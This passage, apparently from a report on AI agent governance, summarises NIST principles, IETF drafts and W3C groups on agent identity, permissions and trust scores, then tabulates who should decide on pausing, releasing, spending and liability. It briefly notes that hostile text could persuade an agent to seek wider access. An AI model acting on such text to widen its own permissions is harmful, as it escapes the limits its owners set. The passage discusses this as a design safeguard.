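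On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for managing agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post by Booth and colleagues (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should also be separate from its decisions about what to try, so that hostile text can't widen its access just by persuading it to seek more.

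NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and a practice guide is still to come. But it points out that companies can already issue narrowly limited credentials that work only with a particular service. It also warns that moving to a modern authorisation system doesn't automatically remove overly broad access.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is adapting established standards for identifying software and delegating access so they work for AI agents. One of the IETF's working groups adopted a draft of proposed practices, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and has replaced it with a newer draft.

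Work on a standard for trust itself is at an earlier stage. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, hosts community groups that anyone can join. *Call for Participation in Agent Trust Protocol (ATP) Community Group* (2026) announced one on 4 June with five named supporters, and says that hosting it doesn't imply endorsement. The group plans specifications for agent identity, privacy and a trust score backed by verifiable credentials, along with tests of whether different systems work together. An email proposing the protocol, *Re: Proposal: Agent Trust Protocol (ATP)*, also describes short-lived permissions and a way to revoke compromised agents across systems. Another W3C group, described in *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, is working on credentials that tie agents to the organisations controlling them, so that two companies' agents can interact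 without a prior agreement between the companies.

These projects mostly concern who an agent is, who controls it and what it may do. A common format for trust scores would let agents exchange them more easily, but it wouldn't make the scores accurate. A company would still have to decide whose credentials to accept and how high a score to require for each action.

### Who should decide what?

The table shows how these arguments apply to the main types of decision. Moving a decision to peers means letting them make it within limits the principal has set.

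| Decision | Who decides | What informs the decision | What would justify moving it to peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer to believe | The agents | Tests first, then corrected confidence | Peers can already decide this |
| Whether to pause a risky action | Any agent | A specific warning, even at low confidence | Peers can already decide this, if false alarms are rare |
| Whether to resume after a pause | The owner | The cause of the warning and evidence of a repair | An agreed test that shows the problem is gone |
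| Whether to release software | The owner or a named engineer | Test results and the reviewers' findings | Quick reversal and a record long enough for the remaining loss |
| Who stands behind an agent | An issuer that others accept | Keys and evidence of ownership | Low stakes, or full deposits that make extra names unprofitable |
| Who may use money or data | Its owner | The task's minimum needs and the agent's trust score | Spending caps, narrow access and the power to cancel it |
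| How to settle a conflict between principals | The principals, or an arbitrator they accept | Each agent's account of what its principal wants | Limits from every principal within which agents may bargain |
| Who pays for harm | The responsible company or its insurer | Logs, outcomes and the terms of the permission | Deposits that cover the worst loss and a reliable way to establish fault |
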